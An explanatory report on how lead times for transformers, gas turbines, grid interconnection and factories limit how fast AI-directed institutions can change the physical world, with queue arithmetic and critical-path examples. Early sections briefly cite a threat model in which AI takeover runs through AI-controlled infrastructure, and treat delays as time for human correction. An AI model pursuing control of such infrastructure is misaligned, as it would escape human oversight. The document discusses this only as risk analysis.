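# Physical lead times for factories, grid connections and equipment as limits on AI speed

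## What a lead time consists of, and why it might limit AI

A lead time is the time from a decision or an order to a working machine, plant or connection. It may be a few weeks for office furniture, but it is usually years for heavy electrical equipment, power plants and chip factories. Anything an AI system designs in an afternoon still has to go through such a lead time before it physically exists.

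AI has sped up some software work, while some heavy equipment has become slower to get. In May 2026 one engineer, supervising copies of the AI model Claude, translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in 11 days. That engineer, Sumner (2026), who works for Claude's maker, Anthropic, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who already knew the original 535,496-line program would have needed about a year. Lead times for large transformers, which the electricity grid needs, have risen from around six months roughly four years ago to more than two years, according to Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*.

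Construction lacks some of what made the Bun project fast. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once on a program split into 1,448 files, and a test suite with a million checks showed whether the result behaved like the original. Two minutes into the main run, the copies began to overwrite each other's work, so Sumner changed their instructions and resumed, which a contractor who has poured a foundation in the wrong place cannot do.

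### The claim about AI

The claim that lead times limit AI has two parts: physical delays limit how fast AI-directed institutions can change the material world, and these delays give people time to correct mistakes.

An AI-directed institution is a company, government agency or army in which AI systems do most of the planning and deciding. It need not own any robots. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI model makes the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee, a journalist who expects physical automation to be slow, thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but hopes people would refuse. Such institutions could therefore appear while construction still depends on human crews and today's suppliers.

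The argument for a physical limit borrows from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies the same reasoning to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Once intelligence is plentiful, he argues, progress depends on whatever is still scarce. One limit is the speed of the outside world. Hardware takes time and experiments often have to follow one another, so a large project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence does not reduce. Amodei expects such limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but he expects intelligence to find ways around more and more of them over time, except for the laws of physics.

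Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its writers call rough, reaches a similar position by comparing AI systems with robots. Developers who have trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies of it straight away, but even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, building millions of them would take years. A complex factory also takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. Forethought therefore expects physical growth to start later than growth in AI ability and to be slower at first, but thinks that robot numbers could eventually double in days or weeks. The disagreement is mainly about how long lead times will continue to matter.

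Surveys of AI researchers also show a gap between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to use, was 2116. That 69-year gap is hard to take literally, because the wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to 15 years and AI has moved fast since 2023. If the respondents did mean it, they had obstacles other than lead times in mind, since no factory takes anything like 69 years to build.

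The time a delay gives people to correct a mistake is what is left of the lead time after they have noticed a harmful project, decided to act and stopped it. This can be zero even when the lead time is long. One reason Forethought gives for caring about the speed of physical growth is that many routes to an AI takeover go through new infrastructure under AI control. Other things equal, faster growth would bring that danger sooner.

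### Transformers, gas turbines and grid connections

Much of the evidence on lead times comes from the electricity industry, since data centres, factories and robots all need power.

A transformer changes the voltage of electricity. The power a line carries is roughly its voltage times its current, while the heat lost in the wire grows with the square of the current. At ten times the voltage, the same power needs a tenth of the current, so the line loses a hundredth as much. Utilities therefore send electricity over long distances at very high voltage and lower the voltage in steps on the way to the customer. Inside the transformer, alternating current in one coil of wire produces a changing magnetic field in a steel core, and that field drives a current in a second coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages.

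Both power plants and their customers need transformers. Trapnell's figures come from Yao and Dvorkin (2026), *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. The study groups transformers with the converters, inverters and backup supplies that link generators, wires and users, and notes that planners often assume all this equipment is readily available. Dvorkin told the press that without this equipment, a company can finish a data centre or a power plant and still have no way to connect it.

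A gas turbine works like a jet engine fixed to the ground. A compressor squeezes air, natural gas burns in it, and the hot gas turns rows of blades on a shaft that drives a generator. A grid connection requires a line to a suitable point on the network, a substation with transformers and switches, and devices that cut the link when there is a fault. It also requires approval from the grid operator, who must first study whether the new plant or customer would overload existing equipment. The projects waiting for this study and approval make up the interconnection queue.

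### The stages of a lead time

Suppose a company decides to build a power plant. Engineers first produce a design, which sets, among other things, the voltage and power the main transformer must handle. The company then needs approval from the authorities that issue permits and from the grid operator. It orders the transformer from a manufacturer, which must fill other customers' orders before starting on it. This delay is called the queue wait. Fabrication and delivery follow. A transformer weighing hundreds of tonnes can require a special railway wagon and a route with strong enough bridges. Construction crews prepare the site and put up the buildings. Commissioning means testing and adjusting the finished plant until it can run as intended. Ramp-up is the period after start-up in which output and quality rise to the planned level. It matters most in factories, where the first months of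 production may yield a lot of scrap.

All of these stages except the queue wait are process time, when somebody is studying, making, building or testing something. In practice, the stages overlap, and other stages also include waiting. For example, a permit application can wait for months before an official spends two days on it.

Published lead times rarely cover the whole sequence. The usual figure for a transformer covers the time from order to delivery, but not the design work before or the installation after. A factory's owner may count from groundbreaking to the first product, or to full output, which can be much later. Two lead times are comparable only if they start and end at the same stages.

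### The critical path

Adding up the stages would overstate how long a project takes, because some of them run side by side. What counts is the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Here is a small data centre project with invented durations:

| Step | Can start after | Duration (months) | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | Decision to build | 6 | 6 |
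| Main transformer, order to delivery | Design and permits | 30 | 36 |
| Grid connection works | Design and permits | 24 | 30 |
| Building | Design and permits | 18 | 24 |
| Installation and commissioning | All other steps | 4 | 40 |

The project takes 40 months, which is the length of its critical path: 6 months for design, 30 for the transformer and 4 for commissioning. If the builders halve the construction time, the building is ready in month 15 instead of month 24, but the project still takes 40 months because the transformer doesn't arrive until month 36.

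Cutting the transformer's lead time from 30 months to 15 shortens the project by only six months, because the critical path moves to the grid connection. The transformer now arrives in month 21, but the grid connection is not ready until month 30, and the project ends in month 34.

If AI systems could finish the design and obtain the permits instantly, the project would take 34 months instead of 40, a saving of 15%. The company could save the same six months without AI by ordering the transformer on the day of the decision, before the design is complete, and risking that it is the wrong one. So a good planner can save time by changing the order of the steps as well as by speeding them up, and AI systems may be good planners.

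Both situations occur in the industry. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), an opinion piece by a company president, describes finished transmission lines and substations left waiting, much like the idle building in the example. Chevron, by contrast, ordered early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), from an industry newsletter, reports that the oil company ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Those two years of waiting overlapped with the search for a customer, but if no customer had signed, Chevron would have had seven turbines on order and nobody to buy their power.

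### Queue waits and physical minimums

For a queue that moves at a steady rate, the wait is easy to calculate:

wait in years = items ahead ÷ items finished per year

If a manufacturer has an order backlog (equipment ordered but not yet delivered) of 100 transformers and finishes 50 a year, a new customer waits two years before work on the order begins. If the work itself takes six months, the lead time is two and a half years, four fifths of which is spent in the queue.

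If the manufacturer opens a second production line and finishes 100 transformers a year, the wait drops to one year. With 60 new orders a year, the backlog shrinks by 40 a year and is gone after two and a half years. The lead time is then back to six months, even though each transformer takes as long to make as before. Without the second line, the backlog would have grown by ten a year, adding about two and a half months to the wait each year.

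Changing the order of the queue can remove one customer's wait immediately. If the newest order moves to the front, it gains two years and each of the 100 orders it passes slips by about a week, so the total wait is unchanged. Dvorkin told Trapnell that utilities already have to outbid data centre developers who can pay a premium for speed. An AI-directed institution with enough money or government backing could probably skip the queue this way for a few projects, but not for a whole industry, because moving everyone to the front leaves the order unchanged.

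The physical minimum is the shortest process time that known methods allow, however much money, priority or planning a project gets. For example, concrete needs about four weeks to reach the strength that engineers usually design for, and building a second concrete plant does not make it harden faster. A new method, such as casting the parts elsewhere in advance, can lower the minimum.

The lead time for a transformer can be much longer than the physical minimum. If manufacturers delivered a given type in six months four years ago and need more than two years today, about a year and a half of the present lead time cannot be a physical minimum, because known methods were enough to deliver it faster. This comparison only works for transformers of the same type, and an average that mixes large and small ones can mislead. More supply does seem to shorten the queue. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment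 Market Outlook* forecasts nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (a measure of how much power the transformers can handle) of new manufacturing capacity in 2026. According to Power Magazine, the smaller transformers that serve local networks have already become easier to get, while large ones still take more than two years.

However, new capacity has its own lead time and needs materials. In Yao and Dvorkin's model of the American grid, copper is the first material to limit the supply of transformers and related equipment, from 2027. They used materials as a stand-in for output because manufacturers keep much of their output data private, so the model cannot show whether factory space or skilled labour would run out before copper. If copper runs out first, a second production line will not shorten the wait, because the manufacturer will be waiting for its suppliers.

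## Connecting to the grid: studies, queues and network upgrades

A new power plant in the United States typically starts selling electricity about five years after its developer asks for a grid connection. Some of that time goes into construction and some into studies, which consist largely of calculations on a computer model of the grid. AI can speed up the calculations, but the plant starts earlier only if the project is waiting on the studies.

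### From request to operation

The developer applies to the grid operator. In much of the country this is an independent organisation such as PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, or MISO, which covers much of the Midwest. Elsewhere it is the local utility. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, outlines the current rules, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) adopted in 2023 as Order 2023. Developers must pay larger deposits than before and control at least 90% of the land they need before they apply.

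The operator studies all the requests from one application period together, as a cluster. Engineers add the proposed plants to a model of the future grid and calculate how much power would flow through each line and transformer. They repeat the calculation with each line or power plant switched off in turn, because the grid has to keep working if any one of them fails. They also check whether circuit breakers could interrupt the larger currents that a fault would cause. Where equipment would overload, they plan a network upgrade, which can range from a new circuit breaker to a new transmission line.

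The operator divides the cost of each upgrade among the plants that make it necessary, roughly in proportion to how much each adds to the problem. Developers who find their share too high can withdraw. For those who stay, engineers work out the design, cost and schedule of the upgrades in a more detailed facilities study. Each developer then signs an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets out who pays for what and how the plant may operate. After that, the grid owner builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant. The last steps are energisation, when crews connect the finished plant to the live grid, and commissioning.

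### Why one withdrawal affects the others

Suppose a line can safely carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), and existing plants send 800 MW through it in the worst hour of the year. Four developers each want to add 100 MW. The line would overload, so the operator plans a second line for $80 million and asks each developer for $20 million.

| Developers remaining | Highest flow on the line (MW) | Second line needed? | Cost for each ($ million) |
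|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | Yes | 20 |
| 3 | 1,100 | Yes | 27 |
| 2 | 1,000 | No | 0 |

If one developer withdraws, the line still overloads and the other three owe about $27 million each, which may persuade another to withdraw. If only two remain, the second line isn't needed and nobody has to pay for it. The operator cannot know which case applies without running the study again. On a real grid, losing one plant also changes the flow on many lines, because electricity divides among all the available paths.

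Before Order 2023, many operators studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Each study assumed that the plants ahead in the queue would be built, so a withdrawal near the front could change the results for everyone behind it. Cluster studies confine more of this disruption to one group, and the order also introduced penalties for withdrawing. Late withdrawals had become common. Among the 2024 withdrawals whose stage Rand and colleagues knew, more than a third came during the facilities study or at the agreement stage.

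### How long the process takes

The median time from connection request to commercial operation was 22 months for American power plants completed in 2008, 36 months for those completed in 2015 and 55 months for those completed in 2024. Rand and colleagues calculated these medians for finished plants with known dates, using the queue lists of seven regional grid operators and 49 other grid areas, which together have about 97% of American generating capacity.

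These medians leave out every project that failed, and 28% of the finished plants lack usable dates. Texas, where connections are faster than in most other regions, supplied 55% of the 2024 sample, so the median for the rest of the country was probably longer than 55 months. Besides the grid connection, the figures include the construction of the plant and any time the developer spent looking for finance or a buyer.

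The time from connection agreement to operation has also grown, from 11 months for plants built in 2007 to 35 months for those built in 2024, although Rand and colleagues had these dates for only 1,161 plants. In California, a typical solar farm built since 2018 took more than four years after its agreement to start operating. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to sales contracts, permits and unfinished transmission lines.

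The 2026 edition, with data to the end of 2025, shows long waits at both stages. According to the American Public Power Association, the median time from request to agreement was well over three years in 2025, and the time to operation was more than five. By the end of 2025, 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% withdraw even after signing an agreement.

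Developers withdraw most projects in this queue before building them, so its size is a poor guide to the wait. At the end of 2025 it held 2,061 gigawatts (GW), where one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. All the power plants in the country had a combined capacity of about 1,320 GW a year earlier. Dividing the backlog by the capacity completed each year, as one can for transformers, would overstate the wait, putting it at decades, because the backlog includes so many plants that will never be built. These projects still take up engineers' time until they are withdrawn.

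Much of the wait seems to come from procedure. Plants under 20 MW go through a separate, simpler process, in which the median time to an agreement was 12 months for the smallest plants and 18 months for those above 5 MW. For plants over 20 MW, the median was about 30 months and hardly changed even for plants ten times as large. If engineering work determined the wait, one would expect it to rise more gradually with plant size. In PJM, some of the delay was time spent waiting for a review to start, because the operator stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 while it worked through its backlog and did not plan to resume until 2026.

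### Whether reform has shortened the wait

*Queues Are Healing* (Interconnection.fyi, 2026) reports that plants completed in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. Interconnection.fyi also collects the data for Berkeley Lab.

Order 2023 probably explains little of this fall. A plant that started up in early 2026 after 4.8 years had entered the queue in 2021, two years before FERC adopted the order. If it needed about three years between agreement and operation, its developer signed in 2023, before the reforms took effect in most regions in 2024. Tax policy may have mattered more. Enverus's *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends* describes developers speeding up solar projects to qualify for federal tax credits before they expire. Half a year is also a short period, and the median fluctuates. It was already just under five years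 for plants built in 2023, according to *Queued Up* (2024), so the new figure may be a return to the earlier level.

The reforms are more likely to have caused developers to withdraw earlier. Developers who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 months in 2024. The median fell even though PJM cleared out 353 requests from 2022 and 2023 in the same period, which must have pushed it up. Earlier withdrawals mean fewer late restudies, so the plants now in the queue may get their agreements sooner.

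A shrinking queue is not always a sign of improvement. In *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data*, Interconnection.fyi attributes the wave of withdrawals in late 2025 partly to a change in tax law. Grid Strategies, in its *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, doubts that the projects that leave are always the right ones, since some owners may withdraw just because they tolerate less risk. Trends in queue size also differ by region. California's queue halved from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, while S&P Global (2026) found that queues grew in Texas and in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains.

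Some grid operators have added fast tracks for connection requests. PJM's takes up to ten large power plants a year (Troutman Energy Report, *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track*, 2026). PJM had 1,942 active requests at the end of 2024, so this helps very few of them. Grid Strategies warns that fast tracks can also take spare grid capacity that other projects could have used.

Britain has gone further than the United States in reforming its connection queue, which had grown to more than 700 GW, several times what the country needs. In December 2025 the system operator, NESO, reordered the queue and gave priority to about 280 GW of generation and storage. To qualify, a project had to be ready to build and fit the government's energy plan. Under Order 2023, American operators mainly ask whether a project is ready, and investors decide which kinds of plant to propose. A British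 developer with land and money can lose its place because the plan already has enough batteries. Both reforms shorten the queue by removing projects, but neither speeds up the construction of transmission lines.

### Data centres and other large consumers

Data centres go through a different process because they take power from the grid instead of supplying it. PJM has no interconnection queue for consumers (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). A data centre's developer applies to the local utility. Utilities report their expected demand to PJM, which includes it in the long-term forecast it uses to plan the grid. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented expected additions to demand.

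Public figures on these waits are therefore less complete than those for power plants. PJM says the study stage takes about two years. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest data centres might wait up to seven years for power.

The new demand is large for the utilities involved. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres will account for 30 GW of that growth. The utility AES Ohio expects more than 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

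In its June 18 order to PJM, FERC began to push for common rules. It proposes to treat a new commercial or industrial customer as a large load if it connects at high voltage and has a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site. FERC found that PJM's rules appeared unreasonable because they lacked provisions on how such customers apply, how PJM studies them and what they pay. PJM had to defend its rules or propose changes. Five other grid operators received similar orders. None of the six orders changes any rules by itself, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

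PJM filed its interconnection proposal on November 16. Under the plan, PJM would study power plants and large consumers together and cut the projected process time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Joint studies can avoid some upgrades, since a data centre next to a new power plant can use much of the plant's output before it reaches the wider grid. Developers would also have to put up money and demonstrate readiness earlier in the process.

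The halving is PJM's own projection, and some of its customers expect the opposite. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for an association of corporate electricity buyers, argues that the plan would slow down both new power plants and new consumers. PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Approval is uncertain, since in October FERC rejected most of an earlier plan that would have let PJM cut power to large consumers that had no matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought the earlier plan intruded on the powers of the states and might be discriminatory.

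Texas runs a largely separate grid and writes its own rules. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new consumers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have filed similar requests elsewhere in the state. The disclosure is meant to identify duplicate requests, since a developer who applies in five places and builds in one makes demand look five times as large. Consumers of this size that connect after 2025 must also let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

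### Software for connection studies

Software has already made parts of these studies much faster. When a grid model includes hundreds of proposed plants, its equations often have no valid solution until an engineer adjusts the settings by hand, which can take weeks. SUGAR, a program from Pearl Street Technologies, finds where the model fails and works out upgrades that would fix the failures. In a test with MISO, it took ten days to produce results similar to those of a first-phase study that had taken nearly two years.

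That comparison probably overstates the saving. Engineers had already collected and corrected the data for the original study, and the two years would have included that work. Software also can't shorten the time that developers get between phases to decide whether to stay. One phase of a recent PJM study was scheduled to last about six months, from December 3, 2025 to June 5, 2026, according to FERC (2026).

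Other projects are at an earlier stage. In April 2025 Google and Tapestry, a project of its parent company Alphabet, announced plans to build AI tools for PJM that would check applications and combine its separate databases and grid models, but they reported no results. In late 2024 the US Energy Department offered up to $30 million for work on AI in connection studies.

Using AI to speed up the studies would shorten only part of a plant's wait. Suppose the studies take two years, as PJM projects under its present rules, and the plant needs another 35 months after the agreement, like those built in 2024. Halving the study time would cut the total from 59 months to 47, a fifth less. If AI completed the studies instantly, 35 months would still remain, about 60% of the original wait. This estimate is rough because the 35-month figure comes from plants across the country, many of them in Texas.

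Faster studies could have indirect benefits too. If a restudy took days, a late withdrawal would do much less harm. Developers could also check many sites before applying and submit only the best one, whereas today some apply mainly to find out what a connection would cost. But AI also makes applications easier to write, which could bring in more of them. Deposits and land requirements would then matter more.

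### Building lines and substations

In explaining its plan, PJM says that neither power plants nor transmission lines are coming online fast enough, and that the speed of the studies is the part its planners can influence. Advanced Energy United (2026), an industry association, calls the delays after the agreement "persistent and opaque". Some of these delays are physical, because a network upgrade may include a substation, which needs transformers with long lead times.

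New transmission lines can take the longest, and most of that time passes before construction begins. Developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006. Permits, route changes, land rights and finance took about 17 years. Construction started in 2023, with completion planned for 2026. Crews can work on many stretches of a line at the same time, but approvals often have to follow one another, and a dispute over one stretch can delay the rest.

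Texas has built lines much faster. In 2008 its regulators chose a plan for roughly 3,600 miles of high-voltage line to carry wind power from West Texas to the state's cities, and builders finished them by early 2014. A single state regulator could approve the whole plan, and all customers shared the cost, so nobody had to wait for individual wind farms to agree to pay. Even so, the project took more than five years. AI could help plan routes and write permit applications, but the SunZia developers would still have needed decisions from officials and landowners.

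Some upgrades don't need a new route. A grid owner can hang higher-capacity wires on existing towers, or install devices that steer power away from a full line. Order 2023 requires operators to consider some of these alternatives.

### Flexible connections

A flexible connection lets a power plant or a consumer start before the upgrades are complete if it agrees to cut its output or consumption when the grid is full. Many lines reach their limits in only a few hours of the year, so these cuts can be small. A data centre that gives up 100 hours a year loses 1.1% of its operating time. If the upgrade takes three years, the data centre gains almost three years of operation by not waiting for it.

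Texas connects power plants in a similar way, called "connect and manage". The grid operator does not make new plants wait for network upgrades, but reduces their output when lines are full. The plants' owners bear the cost in lost sales. Since 2010, connection requests in Texas have taken about 23 months on average to reach an agreement.

Accepting curtailment does not seem to shorten the wait by itself. Operators outside Texas also offer a service in which a plant delivers power only when the grid has room for it. Rand and colleagues found that these requests still took 35 months, against about 36 months for the full service, a difference that could easily be chance. This is probably because they go through much the same study process. Texas has fewer upgrades to design and fewer costs to divide, so a withdrawal causes less disruption.

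Another option is to share an existing connection. A solar farm uses its full connection only around midday, so a battery on the same site can use it in the evening. MISO is studying about 15 GW of such projects and SPP 14 GW, most of them batteries, but this approach has produced little in PJM. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM eyes option to jumpstart surplus interconnection pathway* that observers blame PJM's rules for this.

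Flexible connections for consumers are newer. FERC has told PJM to offer an interim service to data centres that share a site with a power plant. The service is available until the network upgrades for full service are complete, and PJM does not guarantee the power in the meantime (FERC, 2026). A company that trains AI models might accept this more easily than a hospital could, since it can pause some of its work for a few hours. However, each new flexible customer uses some of the grid's spare capacity, so as more of them connect, the lines fill up more often and they all have to cut back for longer.

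Ireland's grid has little room left. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had largely stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator ruled that new data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that can match their demand from the grid. Developers who choose gas turbines for this will have to wait for the turbine manufacturers instead of the grid operator.

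## Transformers and gas turbines: equipment made to order from a full order book

Getting a large gas turbine can take about as long as getting a grid connection. In July 2026 the manufacturer GE Vernova was taking reservations for gas turbines to be delivered in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Manufacturers make gas turbines and large transformers to order, and buyers of both spend much of the lead time waiting for their turn.

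### Making a transformer

Engineers design most large transformers individually to suit the voltages at the site, the fault currents the transformer must survive and the weight limits on the delivery route. The buyer must approve the drawings before the factory cuts any steel, and this stage can take a few months.

A transformer's core consists of sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy of iron and about 3% silicon. Steelmakers roll and heat the steel so that its crystals line up, which reduces the energy lost each time the magnetic field reverses. The sheets are about a quarter of a millimetre thick and have an insulating coating, because large currents would circulate in a solid block and overheat it. A machine cuts the sheets, and workers stack thousands of them, often by hand. The United States has only one producer of this steel, Cleveland-Cliffs.

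Workers wind a transformer's coils from copper wrapped in paper. A large coil can take several weeks. The winder has to keep hundreds of turns tight and leave channels between them for cooling oil. During a fault on the grid, magnetic forces squeeze the coils so hard that a loose one can collapse.

The assembled core and coils then have to dry. Their paper and pressboard insulation absorbs water from the air, up to about 8% of its weight, and the factory must bring this below roughly 0.5% because damp insulation fails at high voltage. Workers heat the whole assembly in a vacuum chamber for several days, usually with kerosene vapour. Drying takes a minimum time because the water leaves by diffusion, and raising the temperature to speed it up would damage the paper. Pressboard that is twice as thick takes about four times as long to dry.

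Next, workers lower the assembly into its tank, fill the tank with oil under vacuum and let it stand while the oil soaks into the insulation. In the final tests, engineers apply artificial lightning strikes and run the transformer hot until its temperature settles. If it fails, they have to drain it, open it, repair it and dry it again, which can add months.

The factory work on a large transformer probably takes three or four months in total. Much of the remaining process time goes into design and into obtaining steel, copper and parts such as bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current through the tank wall. In a 2012 report, *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid*, the US Energy Department put the usual lead time at five to 16 months.

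### How long transformers take to arrive

The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average lead time for transformers at about 50 weeks in 2021. Its survey for the second quarter of 2025, which Power Magazine reports, found lead times of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output to that of the grid. In June 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the American president, used a range of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers.

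| Date of estimate | Source | Type of transformer | Lead time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | US Energy Department | Large power | 22–70 |
| 2021 | Wood Mackenzie | Average of several types | About 50 |
| June 2024 | National Infrastructure Advisory Council | Large | 80–210 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie | Power | 128 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Wood Mackenzie | Generator step-up | 144 |

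GE Vernova's accounts allow a rough check for 2026. Its electrification business, which makes transformers, switchgear and other grid equipment, had an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion in October and quarterly revenue of $3.9 billion (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). At that rate, the backlog equals 2.7 years of revenue, or about 140 weeks. The growth rates Phillips gives imply a ratio of about 2.6 a year earlier, so these figures show no sign that the wait has started to fall. The ratio is a crude measure of the wait, because it mixes different products and some customers order years before they want delivery.

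About half of the 128-week lead time seems to be waiting, either for a place in the factory or for materials that other customers are also waiting for. If the 50 weeks of 2021 were all process time, the other 78 weeks, or 61%, would be waiting. But the 2021 average probably includes smaller transformers, which factories can make faster. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the first drawings. Adding three months for design gives 65 to 74 weeks, which would leave 42% to 49% of the 128 weeks as queue wait. Tarver has an interest in making delivery sound easy, and the magazine found his claim hard to verify, but it is close to the upper end of the Energy Department's range from before the shortage.

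Tarver blames the delay on the way utilities buy. They keep lists of approved suppliers, and a manufacturer that is not on a list may never reach anyone with the authority to add it. Utilities have reason to be cautious, because a large transformer should last for decades and its failure can cut off a town. Even so, checking a new supplier's designs and test records is mostly paperwork, and AI systems could probably speed it up. Buyers can also look abroad. In early 2026 GE Vernova took full ownership of Prolec GE, a transformer maker with a large North American business, and in the first half of the year GE Vernova booked $800 million of American transformer orders that its factories around the world will fill (GE Vernova, 2026).

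Standard designs could also save time. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security and the electricity industry tested a set of three lighter transformers that together replace one large unit. Crews moved them by road from St. Louis to Houston, installed them and had them running in less than a week. A utility that kept such units in storage would not have to wait for the factory, but it would have to pay for equipment that might sit idle for years.

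A buyer who gets a transformer early may still have to wait for other equipment. In the same 2025 survey, Wood Mackenzie found an average lead time of 44 weeks for switchgear, as well as shortages of circuit breakers and cable.

Solid-state transformers may eventually relieve part of the demand for conventional ones. They use power electronics to switch the current thousands of times a second, which allows a much smaller core. By July 2026 GE Vernova had built a 5 MW prototype for a data centre company and expected the first orders in 2027. It received one sooner, for a 6 MW outdoor unit, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on the company's October results. These units could replace some transformers inside a data centre, but the transformer that links a large power plant to the grid handles roughly a hundred times as much power.

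### Making a gas turbine

The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are the blades just behind the burners and the heavy discs that carry them. In the most efficient turbines, the gas that reaches the first row of blades is hotter than the melting point of the blades' metal. The blades survive because air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields the outside.

Metal under load at high temperature slowly stretches, especially along the boundaries between its crystals, so foundries cast the most exposed blades as a single crystal. They mould a wax copy of the blade around a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels. They cover the wax with several layers of ceramic, each of which has to dry, and then melt the wax out. They pour molten nickel alloy into the mould under vacuum, and a machine slowly draws the mould out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies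 from one end to the other. If the mould moves too fast, extra crystals form and the blade is scrap. Chemicals then dissolve the core, and the blade still needs heat treatment, machining, drilling and coating. The sequence takes months, however many furnaces the foundry has.

Only a few foundries can cast these blades, and they also supply jet engine makers. Few forges can make the discs. The forges press ingots weighing many tonnes into shape, heat-treat them and check them for hidden cracks with ultrasound, because a disc that broke at 3,600 revolutions a minute would destroy the turbine. Final assembly is quicker. Workers stack the discs, insert the blades, balance the rotor and lower it into its casing.

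Manufacturers therefore have to order parts long before they deliver a turbine. Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, told investors in July that the castings and forgings for the company's planned increase in output in 2028 would arrive in 2027. A contract with Doosan Enerbility of South Korea, a newcomer to large gas turbines, suggests how long the process takes when the queue is short. In October 2025 Doosan agreed to supply an American technology company with two 380 MW machines by the end of 2026, about 14 months later, although it may have had parts in stock or production under way.

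According to Strazik, a large turbine can need another 18 months on site after delivery before it is fully commissioned, so machines that leave the factory in 2030 and 2031 may start regular operation in 2032 and 2033.

### The turbine makers' order books

In July 2026, GE Vernova held firm orders for 53 GW of gas turbines and slot reservations for another 63 GW, a total of 116 GW. A slot reservation is a paid place in the future production schedule that the customer can later turn into a firm order. The company was about to raise output from roughly 3 GW a quarter to 5 GW, or 20 GW a year, and planned to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

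By the formula for a steady queue, a new customer would wait 116 ÷ 20 = 5.8 years. The planned expansion shortens this. If output in 2029 falls halfway between the plans for 2028 and 2030, the order book clears as follows:

| Period | Output (GW) | Remaining from the 116 GW (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2026 | 10 | 106 |
| 2027 | 20 | 86 |
| 2028 | 24 | 62 |
| 2029 | 27 | 35 |
| 2030 | 30 | 5 |
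| January and February 2031 | 5 | 0 |

The wait is then about four years and eight months, which fits the 2031 slots now on sale.

New contracts have since pushed this date back. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova signed contracts for 52 GW between January and the October results. It had signed 41 GW of these in the first half of the year, so the third quarter added about 11 GW. If the company shipped 5 GW in that quarter as planned, it held contracts for about 122 GW at the end of September, and the last of these turbines would leave the factory in July 2031, more than four months later than the date at the end of June.

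GE Vernova has repeatedly underestimated demand. It had contracts for 62 GW of turbines at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and 83 GW at the end of December. In January it expected to reach about 100 GW during 2026, according to a call transcript from MarketBeat (2026), but it reached that level by the end of March (GE Vernova, 2026). It raised its year-end forecast to at least 125 GW in July and at least 130 GW in October. If it starts 2027 with contracts for 130 GW, it will need until December 2031 to build everything at its planned rates. At those rates, a customer who joined the end of the queue a year earlier could have expected a turbine in late 2029, so one year of new contracts would push delivery back by about two years.

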